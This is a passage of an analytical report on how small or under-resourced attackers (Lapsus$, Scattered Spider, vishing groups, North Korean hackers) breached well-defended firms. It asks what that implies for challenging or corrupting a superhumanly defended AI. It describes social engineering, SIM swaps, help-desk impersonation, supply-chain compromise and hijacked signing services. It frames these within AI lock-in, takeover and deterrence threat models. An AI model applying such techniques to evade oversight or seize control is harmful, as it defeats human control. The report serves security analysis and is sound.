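# Cyber intrusions by under-resourced actors against well-defended organizations

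## The question and the terms needed to judge it

President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry specialists, in 2021 to study the root causes of major hacking incidents (CNN, 2023). In August 2023 the Board published its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups*, an inquiry into break-ins at large companies and government agencies. Lapsus$, a loose group with eight to ten known members, several of them juveniles, was behind many of them. The Board judged the attacks "consistently effective" against some of the best-resourced and best-defended companies in the world. Rob Joyce, a Board member who directed cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, stressed how cheap and well known the techniques were in *Cyber Safety Review Board's examination of the Lapsus$ attacks* (2023). Far larger losses have followed elsewhere,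 up to the $6.3 billion that hackers took from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, a theft that analysts blamed on North Korea (The Korea Times, *Hackers steal $6.3 bil. from Binance in record heist*, 2026).

If a handful of people can break into companies that spend heavily on security, as in these cases, perhaps a weaker party could break into an AI much stronger than itself, or even unseat it. In this report, the challenger is the weaker party, human or AI. Its target is a superhumanly defended AI, meaning a system whose defenses AI designs, monitors and repairs better than any human team could.

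Whether the inference holds matters for two arguments about AI and power. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that an institution run by loyal AI systems could keep its power for millions of years once it had uncontested military and economic dominance. The paper identifies cybersecurity as the main uncertainty about how much control the institution would need. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence in which rival states would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, which assumes that the rivals could reach the system. But a security gap that lets people topple a tyrannical AI also lets a thief corrupt a benign one. The number of potential challengers is growing. Unskilled attackers have long borrowed tools that others wrote, and Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) describes current AI models as able to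 break into networks and steal data with little detailed direction.

### The argument in four steps

Spelled out, the inference runs:

1. The attackers were small.
2. The defenders were strong.
3. The attackers won.
4. The same causes would hold against an AI.

Evidence can test each of these separately, and the conclusion needs all four.

An under-resourced actor is an attacker with far less money, staff and equipment than the organization it attacks. Judging this takes more than a headcount, because the attacker's resources include whatever it bought, borrowed or received from a sponsor. A group of ten may buy entry from an access broker, a criminal who sells working logins or other ways into organizations, and then use software that somebody else wrote. Such a group draws on the labour of a much bigger criminal economy. A hacking unit that works for a government is even harder to call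 under-resourced.

A well-defended organization spends heavily on security and employs specialists, but it may still leave some ways in open. Each intrusion therefore has to be examined to see whether the intruder beat the strong part of the defence or went around it. If the intruder went around it, the case shows that organizations with large security budgets can still have gaps, which is a useful but weaker finding than that small attackers can beat strong defences.

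Whether the attackers won depends on what counts as winning and how many attempts failed. Describing attacks as "consistently effective" does not give their success rate. The Cyber Safety Review Board chose which organizations to approach from those that had already disclosed something publicly. It contacted twelve, of which six supplied material or a briefing, four declined and two never answered. The Board also states that some of Lapsus$'s attempts failed, but nobody can work out from this sample how often such attacks fail.

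**Would the same causes hold against an AI?** The closest published statement of this step is in Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025). Lohn writes that, according to common wisdom, the best attackers will breach any target if they have enough time, which implies that expert-level AI attackers would often succeed even against expert-level AI defenders. Lohn doesn't treat this as settled, because it depends on there being many undiscovered ways in, and defenders working at AI scale might find and fix most of them. The argument also falls short of the inference from Lapsus$, because it starts from the best attackers and matches experts against experts, whereas a challenger is weaker by definition. However, Lohn also notes that a "smarter" model can lose to a dumber, faster one if the contest is a race, which helps the case for the challenger.

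*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarizes a theoretical finding by Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) that extra investment tends to help the attacker when overall investment is low and the defender when it is high. If so, the record of break-ins at companies with ordinary human defenders could be a poor guide to a system that receives far more defensive effort than any company does today.

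*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports experiments in which opposing AI agents each attacked and defended live services. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept the services running, there was no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success and the attackers' success at getting in. This is a fair test of entry between comparable agents, but it doesn't show how a much weaker attacker would fare or what an attacker could hold on to after getting in.

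### Three levels of success

*Entry* means getting in. Reaching the *objective* means getting what the intruder came for. *Lasting control* means holding the system against the owner's response.

Tarn Instruments, an invented company, makes pumps for hospitals and has 9,000 employees, sixty of them in security. On Monday an intruder logs in as one of Tarn's support clerks. This is entry, and the intruder gets no further if the security team locks the account within the hour. If the team misses it, the intruder might copy the designs of an unreleased pump by Wednesday. If those designs were what the intruder came for, it has reached its objective. On Thursday the team notices the unusual traffic, closes the accounts and wipes the machines involved. Tarn cannot undo the copying, but it still has its factories, customers, bank accounts and network, and the intruder has none of them. For lasting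 control, the intruder would have to keep running Tarn's systems while sixty specialists and the police tried to stop it, and while anyone with access to the server room could cut the power.

How far an intruder needs to go depends on the objective. A thief who wants money or files may need only minutes. A spy who wants to read Tarn's mail for a year has to stay inside unnoticed, but that is different from lasting control because it may end as soon as Tarn looks in the right place. A saboteur who erases Tarn's records has reached an objective, even though Tarn may be back at work within days if it kept good backups.

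The same distinctions apply to an AI. Copying its files or corrupting one of its tasks would be an objective. To unseat it, a challenger would need lasting control, or would have to do damage that the system and its owners could not repair. Repair might be easy. Forethought expects a dominant institution to keep copies of everything important all over the world, so destroying the institution would require destruction on a worldwide scale.

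### The stages of an intrusion

Most intrusions go through roughly the same stages, beginning with *research*. Tarn's intruder reads staff profiles, works out who reports to whom and learns which outside firm answers the help-desk phone. State hackers can put enormous effort into this stage. Lohn quotes Joyce, who once led the NSA's offensive hacking team, as saying that the team took the time to know a network better than the people who designed it.

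The intruder next gains a *foothold*, the first account or device they control inside the organization. They often get it by *social engineering*, which means deceiving a person into granting access or revealing information. A foothold may be of little use by itself. For example, Tarn's support clerk can open customer complaints but not pump designs.

So the intruder turns to *lateral movement*, going from the foothold to other accounts and machines inside the organization, and looks for accounts with wider permissions. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that intruders often did this by searching for passwords and access keys that staff had left in documents or chat channels. An intruder who logs in with a genuine password looks much like an employee at work in the company's logs. Some intruders also add their own accounts or devices so that they keep access if they lose the clerk's login.

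The intruder then pursues the *objective*. The *owner's response*, which may come early or late, consists of noticing the intruder, cutting off access, and repairing the damage. Intruders sometimes prompt this response themselves. In at least one case the Board describes, the attackers boasted in public that they had access, and the victim shut them out and disrupted the theft of its data.

The stages follow a looser order than this suggests, since an intruder who has just got in usually has to start researching again from the inside. Still, many stages depend on earlier ones, and a mistake at any of them can reveal the attack. This is the reasoning behind *defence in depth*, the use of several independent barriers so that passing one does not give the intruder the whole system. If an intruder has a one-in-five chance of passing each of three independent barriers, the chance of passing all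 three in one attempt is 1 in 125. But if one administrator's login opens all three, they are not independent, and the chance is back to one in five. Some flaws also expose valuable data directly. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, which let attackers read other users' private information from web servers, with few further defences in the way.

### Logins, software flaws and suppliers

A password shows only that the person logging in knows it, so anyone who steals, buys or guesses it can use it too. A common way to steal one is *phishing*, in which the attacker sends a message that leads the user to a fake copy of a real site, where the user types the password.

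*Multi-factor authentication* requires proof of identity besides the password. This is usually something the user has, like a physical key or a phone that supplies a code, or something the user is, like a fingerprint. Its forms differ greatly in strength, and the table lists them from weakest to strongest, following the Board's ranking.

| Extra proof | What the user does | How intruders get round it |
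|---|---|---|
| Code by text message or phone call | Types in the code | They get the phone company to move the user's number to their own SIM card, or phish the code |
| Prompt in a phone app | Taps to approve | They send prompt after prompt until the user gives in |
| Code from an app, or a number to match | Types in the code or number | They phish the code through a fake site |
| Phishing-resistant login, such as a security key or smart card | Touches the key or unlocks the device | They look for a way round the login itself |

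Even the weakest of these is better than a password alone. Only the last one uses cryptography to tie the login to the genuine site. In the common design, the user's device holds a secret key made for one web address and proves who the user is by signing a fresh challenge from that address. A look-alike site has a different address, so the device produces nothing that the real site would accept. The user never sees the key and so cannot read it out to a caller. However, this protects only the login, so an intruder who calls the help desk and persuades it to register a new device on the clerk's account will have a valid key.

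Other intrusions exploit flaws in software. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed, so the user has no fix to install. Much more often, attackers use a flaw for which the maker has published a fix that the organization has not installed. The difference matters a lot for the argument about AI, because a break-in through an old flaw is evidence about the defender's diligence, while a zero-day can get past a defender who installed every available fix. The Board reports that researchers saw no zero-days in the attacks it studied; every software flaw they observed was well known and had a fix available. Lohn expects attackers to need more zero-days as their targets become harder to break into.

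A *supply-chain attack* reaches the target through a supplier or contractor that it trusts. Tarn, for example, pays an outside help-desk firm to reset its staff's passwords. An intruder who takes over one computer at that firm may be able to reset them too, without having to get past the defences that Tarn's sixty specialists built. In practice, this makes Tarn about as hard to break into as the least careful firm with access to its systems. The Board found that organizations did not always include such contractors when they assessed their risks.

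## How Lapsus$ and later groups got in through employees and logins

Lapsus$ attacked organizations under that name from 2021 until September 2022. By some accounts it grew out of two older groups, one of which specialized in hijacking phone numbers and forging police requests. Members drifted between groups, and security companies disagreed about who had carried out which attack. The Cyber Safety Review Board therefore studied Lapsus$ together with several similar groups and did not try to attribute each attack. The methods it describes were common to all these groups and do not represent the sequence of a single attack.

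### Research and forged police requests

The intruders first learned how a target worked. They found employees' photographs, the structure of departments and the names of business partners on public pages, and they talked staff into revealing more, including what the company would do in a crisis. A caller who knows the manager's name and the usual procedure for a password reset sounds much like an employee. The intruders also scanned networks for exposed services, as a professional tester would. None of these techniques was new, but they gave the intruders what the Board calls a "remarkable understanding" of their targets' business and its weak points.

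Some of the personal details came from phone and internet companies, which gave them to people posing as police. US law allows these companies to release a customer's data immediately when a government agency reports a danger to life. The intruders forged such requests, added police logos and sent them from hacked government email accounts. The Board learned of at least 112 internet domains that attackers had used to send fake requests, some belonging to real police agencies. The industry had no standard process for emergency requests, and companies often couldn't check who had sent one. Employees who took time to investigate would also risk a life if the request was real. Some members of Lapsus$ used what they learned to extort individuals, for example by getting into their accounts and finding private photographs. The group also used the details to hijack phone numbers.

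### Getting a working login

The simplest method was to call the support desk. The caller posed as an employee who could not log in, answered the security questions with information from the research stage, and asked for a new password. In other cases the intruders phoned, texted or emailed employees and sent them to a copy of the company's login page. Some of these copies also captured the *session token*, data that a site gives the browser after login so that the user does not have to log in again on every page. Until the token expires, whoever holds it can usually use the account without a password or code.

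When a login also needed approval in a phone app, the intruders kept sending prompts, sometimes late at night, until the employee approved one. The Board also heard of a few cases in which they posed as the help desk in a chat message and advised the employee to approve the prompt.

SIM swaps worked without any mistake by the targeted employee. Phone companies normally do a SIM swap when a customer gets a new phone, moving the customer's number to the new SIM card. Lapsus$ first gathered the victim's name, number and service details, partly through the forged emergency requests. It then took over the accounts of employees or contractors at the phone company and used the company's customer-management tools to move the number to a SIM card it held. From then on, the victim's calls and texts went to Lapsus$. The group could request a password reset for the victim's email or work account and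 receive the one-time link or code.

Attackers also took over phone numbers through phone shops, by putting malware on the shops' sales systems and stealing devices that staff used to change customers' service. According to leaked chats that the Board cites, Lapsus$ tried to take over numbers belonging to staff of the FBI and the Defense Department, but failed because those accounts had extra protection. The phone company could therefore make a number harder to move, but had not done so for everyone.

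Some groups bribed an insider or bought a working login instead of using deception. Fewer got in through old flaws in internet-facing servers.

### From the first account to the administrators' accounts

Once inside, the intruders looked for passwords and keys that would give them more access. According to the Board, they found administrators' passwords in a spreadsheet, access keys for Amazon's cloud service in the chat program Slack, and an administrator's login in a script on a badly configured network drive. They also read internal guides on how to reach the source code. Companies write such guides for new employees, who need much the same information as an intruder.

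Lapsus$ also relied on technical skill. An estimated 40 to 60% of its compromises involved exploiting Active Directory, the Windows system that manages accounts and permissions across an organization's network. The group typically did this after a person or a stolen login had provided a foothold. Active Directory also stores the scrambled passwords of all the network's users, so an intruder who controls it can often act as almost anyone in the company. The estimate comes from one security company that the Board does not name, and one company sees only part of a group's work.

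The intruders were skilled at using what others had discovered. The Board found that researchers saw no zero-days in these attacks and that the intruders mostly used well-known tools. They exploited flaws in Active Directory for which the victims had not installed the available patches, and some victims had also misconfigured the system. Whoever controls Active Directory can pass every barrier that relies on it for permissions, so its compromise can defeat defence in depth.

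Some intruders added their own accounts and devices and also disabled security software. One victim found that intruders had deleted its detection system from its cloud service. Lapsus$ was also known to join the calls and chat channels in which a victim's staff planned their response, where it could learn which accounts they would close next. Once, it took over a shared screen and deleted resources while the victim watched.

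### The attack on Okta through its support contractor

Okta sells login services that its customers' employees use to reach their other work software, so someone who could reset logins at Okta could get into many companies at once. In January 2022 an intruder tried to reach those customers through a contractor. The Board treats the case as a three-stage attack, from the contractor to Okta and then to its customers.

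The contractor was Sitel, which supplied some of Okta's customer-support staff through Sykes, a company it had bought in 2021. The intruder had access to Sitel's systems from 16 to 21 January. The Hacker News (2022) reported that a security researcher, Bill Demirkapi, later published a two-page timeline of the intrusion, apparently written by Mandiant, the firm Sitel had hired to investigate. VentureBeat's *Okta says document appears to be part of report on Lapsus$ breach* reports that Okta did not dispute the document's authenticity. The timeline mentions a spreadsheet whose file name suggests that it held administrators' passwords exported from a password manager. According to iTnews' *Lapsus$ hackers exploited Okta supplier's security lapses*, the intruder apparently used such passwords to create new accounts in Sitel's network.

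The intruder next tried to get into Okta, but the first attempt failed. At 23:18 UTC on 20 January, Okta's security team received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the login challenge that followed, so the intruder could not get in. According to the timeline Okta (2022) published in March, the company ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account within 70 minutes of the alert.

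But the intruder also had remote control of a Sitel engineer's computer that was already logged in to Okta. Okta compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop left open in a café. Because the engineer had logged in, the intruder did not have to log in or pass multi-factor authentication. Sitel owned and managed the machine, so Okta had to rely on Sitel to learn what had happened on it.

The intruder could do little with this access. In its final account, Okta (2022) reported that the intruder had controlled the computer for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January. During that time, the intruder opened two customers' accounts in Okta's support tool and looked at some information in other programs, but did not manage to change any settings, reset any passwords or pose as a customer. Okta had built the support tool so that engineers could do only what their job required. Neither the engineers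 nor an intruder controlling one of their computers could use it to create or delete users, download customer databases or reach Okta's source code.

Okta took two months to find this out. It sent Sitel technical evidence on 21 January, and the investigators' report to Sitel is dated 10 March. Okta received a summary on 17 March and admitted it should have acted on it faster. On 22 March Lapsus$ posted screenshots of Okta's tools online, and Okta's team took an hour and a half to connect them with the January incident. Okta still could not tell which customers the intruder had reached, so it assumed the worst and went through more than 125,000 log entries covering everything Sitel's staff had done over the five days. It announced that up to 366 customers, about 2.5% of the total, might have been affected, then lowered the figure to two a month later.

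These findings come from Okta, which had every reason to prefer a small number, although it based them on an outside firm's forensic report and gave that report to the customers concerned. If they are right, the intruder got in but achieved very little of its objective. Okta's login had worked, but the intruder bypassed it through a computer that Okta did not manage. The support tool then limited what the intruder could do. A tool with broader permissions could have made the same 25 minutes disastrous for many companies. Okta ended its contract with Sitel and began directly managing every outside device with access to its support tools.

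### Nvidia, Samsung, Microsoft, Uber and Rockstar

The other famous victims lost more. The Board names most of them only in its footnotes. Lapsus$ claimed to have taken a terabyte of data from the chip maker Nvidia, and it released about 150 gigabytes. It demanded that Nvidia remove a limit on cryptocurrency mining from its products. The stolen files included two code-signing certificates, which software makers use to prove that a program is theirs, and malware signed with them later appeared.

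Lapsus$ copied 190 gigabytes of source code from Samsung and about 37 gigabytes from more than 250 Microsoft projects. Microsoft was the company that benefited from the boasting described earlier. Lapsus$ announced its access while it was still copying, which let Microsoft's team cut the download short.

In September 2022, an intruder who had an Uber contractor's password kept trying to log in until the contractor approved one of the prompts, as Uber explained soon afterwards. The login in a script on a network drive, mentioned above, comes from this case. The intruder downloaded Slack messages and information from an invoice management tool, and accessed outside researchers' reports to Uber about flaws in its systems. In the same month, someone broke into Rockstar Games and published material from an unfinished game, including clips. The evidence for what was taken comes partly from the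 intruder's own post on a fan forum. According to Lanterman (2023), a court later found that an 18-year-old member of Lapsus$ had leaked the clips while breaking his bail conditions.

Judging by their budgets, these organizations were well defended, but they had often not spent the money on protecting logins. The Board found that expensive security software on employees' computers did not protect their logins against social engineering. It traced some of the gaps to attempts to save money, such as outsourcing the help desk and letting staff use their own computers. Intruders who had taken over an employee's private device could use it to get into the company.

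### From Scattered Spider to the Salesforce thefts

The Cyber Safety Review Board published its recommendations in August 2023. The next month, MGM Resorts and Caesars Entertainment, two of the largest casino companies in the United States, disclosed break-ins, though the one at Caesars had happened in August. Security companies attributed both attacks to Scattered Spider, their name for a loose set of mostly young, English-speaking hackers. Caesars told US regulators that the intruders had used social engineering against its outside IT support company. Accounts of the MGM attack, some from the hackers, describe a call to the help desk by someone posing as an employee. *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) cites attacks that September as further evidence that the Board's findings were timely.

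Intruders attacked the British retailer Marks and Spencer in April 2025, and press reports linked this attack to Scattered Spider too. The company's chairman, Archie Norman, told a parliamentary committee that the intruders had got in by impersonating someone and that a third party was involved. The intruders at Okta, Caesars and Marks and Spencer all got in through an outside firm.

Another group, ShinyHunters, targeted users of a single product, Salesforce, a cloud service where companies keep customer records. In 2025, callers posing as IT staff phoned employees at these companies. Google, which calls these attackers UNC6040, reported that the callers persuaded employees to connect a program to their company's Salesforce account. The program looked like a standard tool for moving data, but it let the attackers copy the customer records. Google found no flaw in Salesforce's software behind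 these thefts. The employees had logged in properly and had permission to connect programs.

The hackers claimed to have stolen more than a billion Salesforce records in two separate campaigns, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Extortionists benefit from claiming a large number, so the figure is best taken as an upper limit. A commentator in Security Magazine's *IT Support Impersonated in Voice Phishing Campaign* said the callers belong to the Com, a wider, loosely knit community that includes Scattered Spider. That would explain how the same tricks pass so easily from one group name to the next.

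### The telephone campaigns of 2026

The calls continued in 2026 with a technical improvement. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes a group, which Google calls UNC6671, that combines a phone call with a fake login page. The page passes everything the employee types to the real site. When the real site asks for the second proof, the employee supplies it, and the attackers receive the logged-in session. A code that expires in thirty seconds doesn't stop them, because they use it immediately. The stolen login is usually for *single sign-on*, a service like Okta's that opens many work programs with one login.

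The same group seems to have hit retail and hospitality companies from February. Infosecurity Magazine's *BlackFile Group Targets Retail and Hospitality with Vishing Attacks* (2026) reports that the group used no malware or tools of its own. *Hackers Target Blackstone, CME and Other Wall Street Firms in Phone-Based Scam* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that by August the targets included the investment firm Blackstone and the exchange operator CME, though being targeted does not mean they were breached.

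The callers changed their cover stories as defences changed. In one wave, they told employees that the company was updating its multi-factor authentication, according to ITPro's *Google issues warning over ShinyHunters-branded vishing campaigns*. Later in the year, they often called employees on their private mobile phones about "mandatory, urgent" security migrations, according to PYMNTS's *Hackers Spoof IT Helpdesk Numbers to Steal Enterprise Cloud Data*. SecurityWeek lists some of the web addresses the group used, and most contain the word "passkey". The attackers took advantage of the fact that employees had good reason to expect messages about passkeys, a form of the phishing-resistant login that the Board had urged companies to adopt.

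Another group, UNC3753, emailed employees messages that made them worry about security, then phoned them posing as the help desk that would deal with the problem, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. UNC3753 picked people of all ranks whose details were on their employers' websites.

In November, Unit 42's *Dialing for Data* (2026) described more attacks of this type by groups from the Com. The attacks had increased sharply around August. According to the summary in IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026), within minutes of the call the attackers had the employee's password, had registered their own login device and were running a script that copied mailboxes and shared files. The company learned of the theft from a message in its own chat program.

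Unit 42 also counted the web addresses that the callers set up to imitate particular organizations. In August financial companies appeared about twice as often as healthcare organizations, but in September healthcare overtook them. Australia's share rose from under 1% in September to about 13% in October. These counts show whom the attackers prepared to call but don't measure how many calls succeeded. Some calls failed, and the attackers sometimes tried the same organization again weeks later.

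It is still unclear who the callers are. Google's best guess is that the same people are behind BlackFile and four other extortion brands, but it says the brands may instead be splinter groups or customers of the same phishing service. Okta has linked an active group of callers, formerly associated with ShinyHunters, to INCEPTION, a new site for publishing stolen data, but nobody has confirmed who runs the site, according to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026). ShinyHunters' own claim to have returned was also unverified in late November (Ofonagoro, *ShinyHunters Return Claim Surfaces on New Leak Site*, 2026).

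ShinyHunters uses zero-day exploits as well as phone calls, according to Sekoia's *Gotta Breach 'Em All! The Journey Of ShinyHunters*. Its record is therefore weaker evidence than that of Lapsus$ for what attackers can do with simple means.

### Why the method still worked

In several of the cases above, nobody at the victim company could have prevented the breach by being more careful. The Board cites an estimate by the telecoms company Verizon that 73% of data breaches between November 2021 and October 2022 involved a human element, but this counts every breach in which a person's action played a part, whether or not more care would have prevented it. The table separates weaknesses of people from weaknesses of procedure (the rules staff follow) and design (what the technology allows).

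| What the intruders used | Where the weakness lay | Could a careful employee have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords left in files and chats | Mostly people | Yes |
| Repeated login prompts | People and design: one tap approves a login that the user did not start | Yes, but only by refusing every time |
| Fake page that passes on the code | People and design: the code works wherever the user types it | Sometimes |
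| Password reset by the help desk | Procedure: the checks use facts that outsiders can learn | Not if the caller has the right answers |
| Forged police request | Procedure: often no way to check the sender | Only by delaying what might be a real emergency |
| SIM swap | Procedure at the phone company, and design: the login trusts a phone number | No, the user takes no part |
| Contractor's logged-in computer | Procedure and design: an outside firm managed the device | Nobody at Okta could |

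Companies could have fixed many of these weaknesses much earlier. Criminals were using fraudulent SIM swaps in South Africa in 2007, and the FBI warned American companies about them in 2019. But an unnamed technology company told the Board that stricter checks are hard to introduce, because phone companies have to keep the service easy for honest customers, including people who have lost their identity papers, are travelling abroad or are suffering domestic abuse. The phone company would also have to pay for a stricter check, while most of the benefit would go to the customer's employer or bank. Most contracts with outside contractors also did not clearly state who was responsible for preventing or responding to an attack, and clients had few ways to verify a contractor's security.

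Phishing-resistant logins work against fake pages, and the Board found that hardware-based ones held up best. It also found that many organizations struggled to introduce them because they were awkward to use or did not fit the way people worked. A company that gives everyone a security key also needs a way to replace lost ones. Suppose a salesman at Tarn Instruments, the invented pump maker, leaves his bag on a train the evening before a big tender, with his laptop, phone and key inside. He calls the help desk from a borrowed phone, in a hurry and unable to prove who he is in any of the usual ways. An impostor would sound the same. Tarn can make him appear on video or come to the office in the morning, but if it lets the clerk restore his access after a few questions, anyone who can answer them can get into his account without the key.

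The shift to cloud services has probably made these intrusions easier. Lapsus$ often had to get from its foothold to an administrator's account before it reached anything valuable, and defenders could notice it at each step. In the 2026 attacks, an ordinary employee's single sign-on could give direct access to mailboxes and shared files. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that stolen or misused identities underpinned 83% of the compromises it analysed for the second half of 2025. That figure isn't limited to phone-based attacks, since it also includes stolen session tokens.

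These intrusions don't prove that the Board's advice failed where companies followed it, because news reports cover the companies that the callers got into and rarely identify the kind of login the employee had. A fake page that passes on codes would not work against a properly enforced security key, so the success of such pages in 2026 suggests that many organizations still accepted a weaker login method, at least as a fallback.

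The damage one deceived employee can do depends largely on how the company's systems are designed. The intruder in Okta's support tool could view two customers' accounts but not change them, whereas an employee who connected the wrong program to Salesforce could give away the company's customer records in a single phone call. Training might have stopped some of those calls from succeeding. Limiting which programs employees could connect, or how many records each could export, would have helped even when the caller was convincing.

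## How North Korean hackers stole billions from cryptocurrency exchanges

North Korean hackers steal money directly, whereas groups like Lapsus$ and BlackFile mostly copied data and then tried to get someone to pay for it. US authorities blame North Korean hackers for the two largest cryptocurrency thefts on record, about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 and about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026. The early stages of both resembled Lapsus$ intrusions, involving a supplier's laptop, hijacked login sessions, and an employee deceived by a stranger. But an intruder who reaches the right system at an exchange can send away billions in minutes, with no bank in between to delay the payment.

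### How an exchange pays out

A cryptocurrency exchange is a company where customers buy, sell and store digital money such as bitcoin. The money exists as entries in a *blockchain*, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly without a bank in charge. Each account, or wallet, has a private key, a long secret number. To move money, the owner writes a transaction and uses the key to compute a signature for it. The computers on the network check the signature against the transaction and a public number belonging to the wallet. If the signature is valid, the transfer goes through, and normally nobody can reverse it.

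In practice, nobody can produce a valid signature without the key, or change the amount or recipient after signing without invalidating the signature. But the check doesn't consider who wrote the transaction, so if a thief writes a transfer and the exchange's key signs it, the transfer is valid.

A cryptocurrency exchange usually holds the keys to its customers' coins, pools the coins in its own wallets and records how much it owes each customer. When a customer asks for a withdrawal, the exchange's software checks the balance, writes a transaction and passes it to a signing service that controls the keys. To pay customers quickly, exchanges keep some funds in *hot wallets*, which are connected to the internet and can send payments without a person approving each one. *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* (Donnelly, 2026), a reconstruction from public blockchain records, reports that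 one Binance hot wallet had sent 18.9 million transactions, too many for staff to read. Exchanges usually keep other funds in *cold wallets*, whose keys stay offline and which often need several people to approve a transfer.

Suppose the bank of Tarn Instruments, the invented pump maker, immediately paid any order carrying Tarn's seal and gave no refunds. Tarn keeps the seal in a vault, where a clerk stamps every order that comes through a slot from the accounts office. It would be much easier for a burglar to get into the accounts office and push an order through the slot than to break through the vault door, which could take years.

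### Bybit and its altered signing page

Bybit kept a large stock of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in a cold wallet. Several employees, each with a separate key, had to approve any transfer from it, so an attacker would have had to get into several people's devices to steal the keys. The employees used software from a supplier called Safe, which displayed the transfer on a web page and collected their signatures.

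The attackers went after Safe instead, making this a supply-chain attack. They compromised a Safe developer's laptop and hijacked the developer's login sessions to bypass multi-factor authentication. They then altered the page where Safe's customers reviewed and signed transfers, but only for Bybit, so other customers saw nothing unusual to report.

On 21 February 2025, Bybit's staff used the page to approve what looked like a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. The transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the cold wallet, and the attackers emptied it.

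Requiring several approvals protects a company against one careless or dishonest employee. It did little for Bybit because all the approvers relied on the same page, so one alteration was enough to get past all of them. A signer could in principle have compared the page with what the signing device was about to sign, but such devices often show a complicated transaction as code that most approvers can't read.

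The FBI attributed the theft to TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. According to *How North Korea perfected the crypto heist* (Sabin, 2026), the theft was the largest in cryptocurrency on record until the same group apparently stole more from Binance.

### Drift and Bitget

Two smaller thefts came between those at Bybit and Binance. In one, on 1 April 2026, hackers took about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain for futures contracts with no expiry date. According to the law firm Crowell's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), the attackers exploited people's trust and did not break into a digital wallet in the traditional sense. Greig's *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (2026) reports that the operation involved fake companies. Drift blamed a North Korean group that security firms call UNC4736. That label differs from TraderTraitor,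 so the thefts may not all be the work of one team.

In September 2026, the exchange Bitget lost $387 million "the same way" as Binance, according to Donnelly. Donnelly wrote this the day after the Binance theft, before Binance had explained how the attackers got in, so the comparison is best read as covering only the last step, in which an exchange's own systems signed the thief's transactions. If the comparison is right, other exchanges, including Binance, had about five weeks' warning that this step worked, which makes it harder to excuse Binance for having no procedure ready for it.

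### How the attackers reached Binance's signing service

In a short *Security Incident Update* published within hours of the theft, Binance said it suspected that a single engineer's compromised laptop had let an attacker submit unauthorized withdrawals. On 3 November Binance (2026) published its initial findings, which describe a much longer operation against several engineers.

In June, an engineer on Binance's wallet development team installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a common tool for managing software, while trying to set up an AI coding assistant. An advertisement placed the tampered version above the real one in a search engine, a person familiar with the incident told Reuters (*Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*, The Straits Times, 2026). Binance detected the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers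 had already learned the engineer's role and who else was on the team.

In September, the attackers found a second engineer, who was looking for a new job. Someone posing as a project director at a nonexistent company wrote to the engineer on a genuine recruitment platform. Several rounds of interviews followed, including a video call with the supposed chief executive, according to *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026). The engineer then downloaded a programming test containing malware, which gave the attackers their foothold. Binance's security software did not detect the malware, and the attackers removed traces of what they had done.

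**20 October.** The attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. One of the developers seems to have been the engineer whose computer Binance had replaced in June, since the Straits Times counts only three engineers in all. In the process, the attackers also found an access token that let its holder install programs on Binance's servers, according to Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026).

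On 29 October, the attackers worked from one wallet developer's computer, using credentials stolen from the other developer. They installed their own program, which could send requests to the service that signs Binance's transactions.

Binance was right to replace the computer and credentials in June. This shut the attackers out of that machine, but they still knew what they had learned from it. Knowing who worked on the wallets would have been very useful in October, when the attackers had to choose which colleagues' systems to target from an engineer's computer. Binance has not shown that they chose this way, but it would explain how they got from that computer to the right two people.

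Binance, which lost $6.3 billion in the attack, calls it "highly sophisticated", but the company has an interest in describing it that way. The first steps were not new. Specialists and officials had warned for years about North Korean hackers posing as recruiters, and Binance had stopped 57 suspected North Korean attempts that year, some of them fake job offers. But few of Binance's engineers had direct access to the wallets, and the attackers spent nearly five months finding a way to reach two of them. That took patience and planning more than rare technical skill, at least until the last step.

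These findings may change. Richard Teng, Binance's co-chief executive, said the attackers used a mechanism that destroyed their tools and traces as they went, so this account may be incomplete. Binance has since hired Mandiant and two other security firms to review its security (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*).

### The last twenty minutes

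Donnelly dates the first preparations visible on public blockchains to about 37 hours before the theft. Some accounts say that the attackers began preparing only 36 hours before it, but this refers only to the visible preparations. In that time the attackers set up a wallet to receive money, wrote the program they would use and rehearsed the takeover on three wallets of their own, moving a few dollars each time. Anyone could have seen these transactions, but nobody had a reason to connect them with Binance.

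The timeline below combines the times in Donnelly's reconstruction with those that Radar Digital takes from Binance's account.

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 20:05 to 20:09 | The attackers take 233 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, from five hot wallets, then move on to bitcoin and other assets |
| 20:20 | Binance's biggest Ethereum hot wallet comes under the attackers' control |
| 20:24 | One transaction takes about $2.53 billion from that wallet |
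| 21:29 | Binance posts that users' funds are safe |
| 23:56 | The last unauthorized transfer goes through |
| 00:10 | Binance finishes cancelling the attackers' control of one wallet |

The theft had two parts. In the first, the attackers had Binance's systems sign payments to them, one after another. These looked like ordinary withdrawals except for their size and destination.

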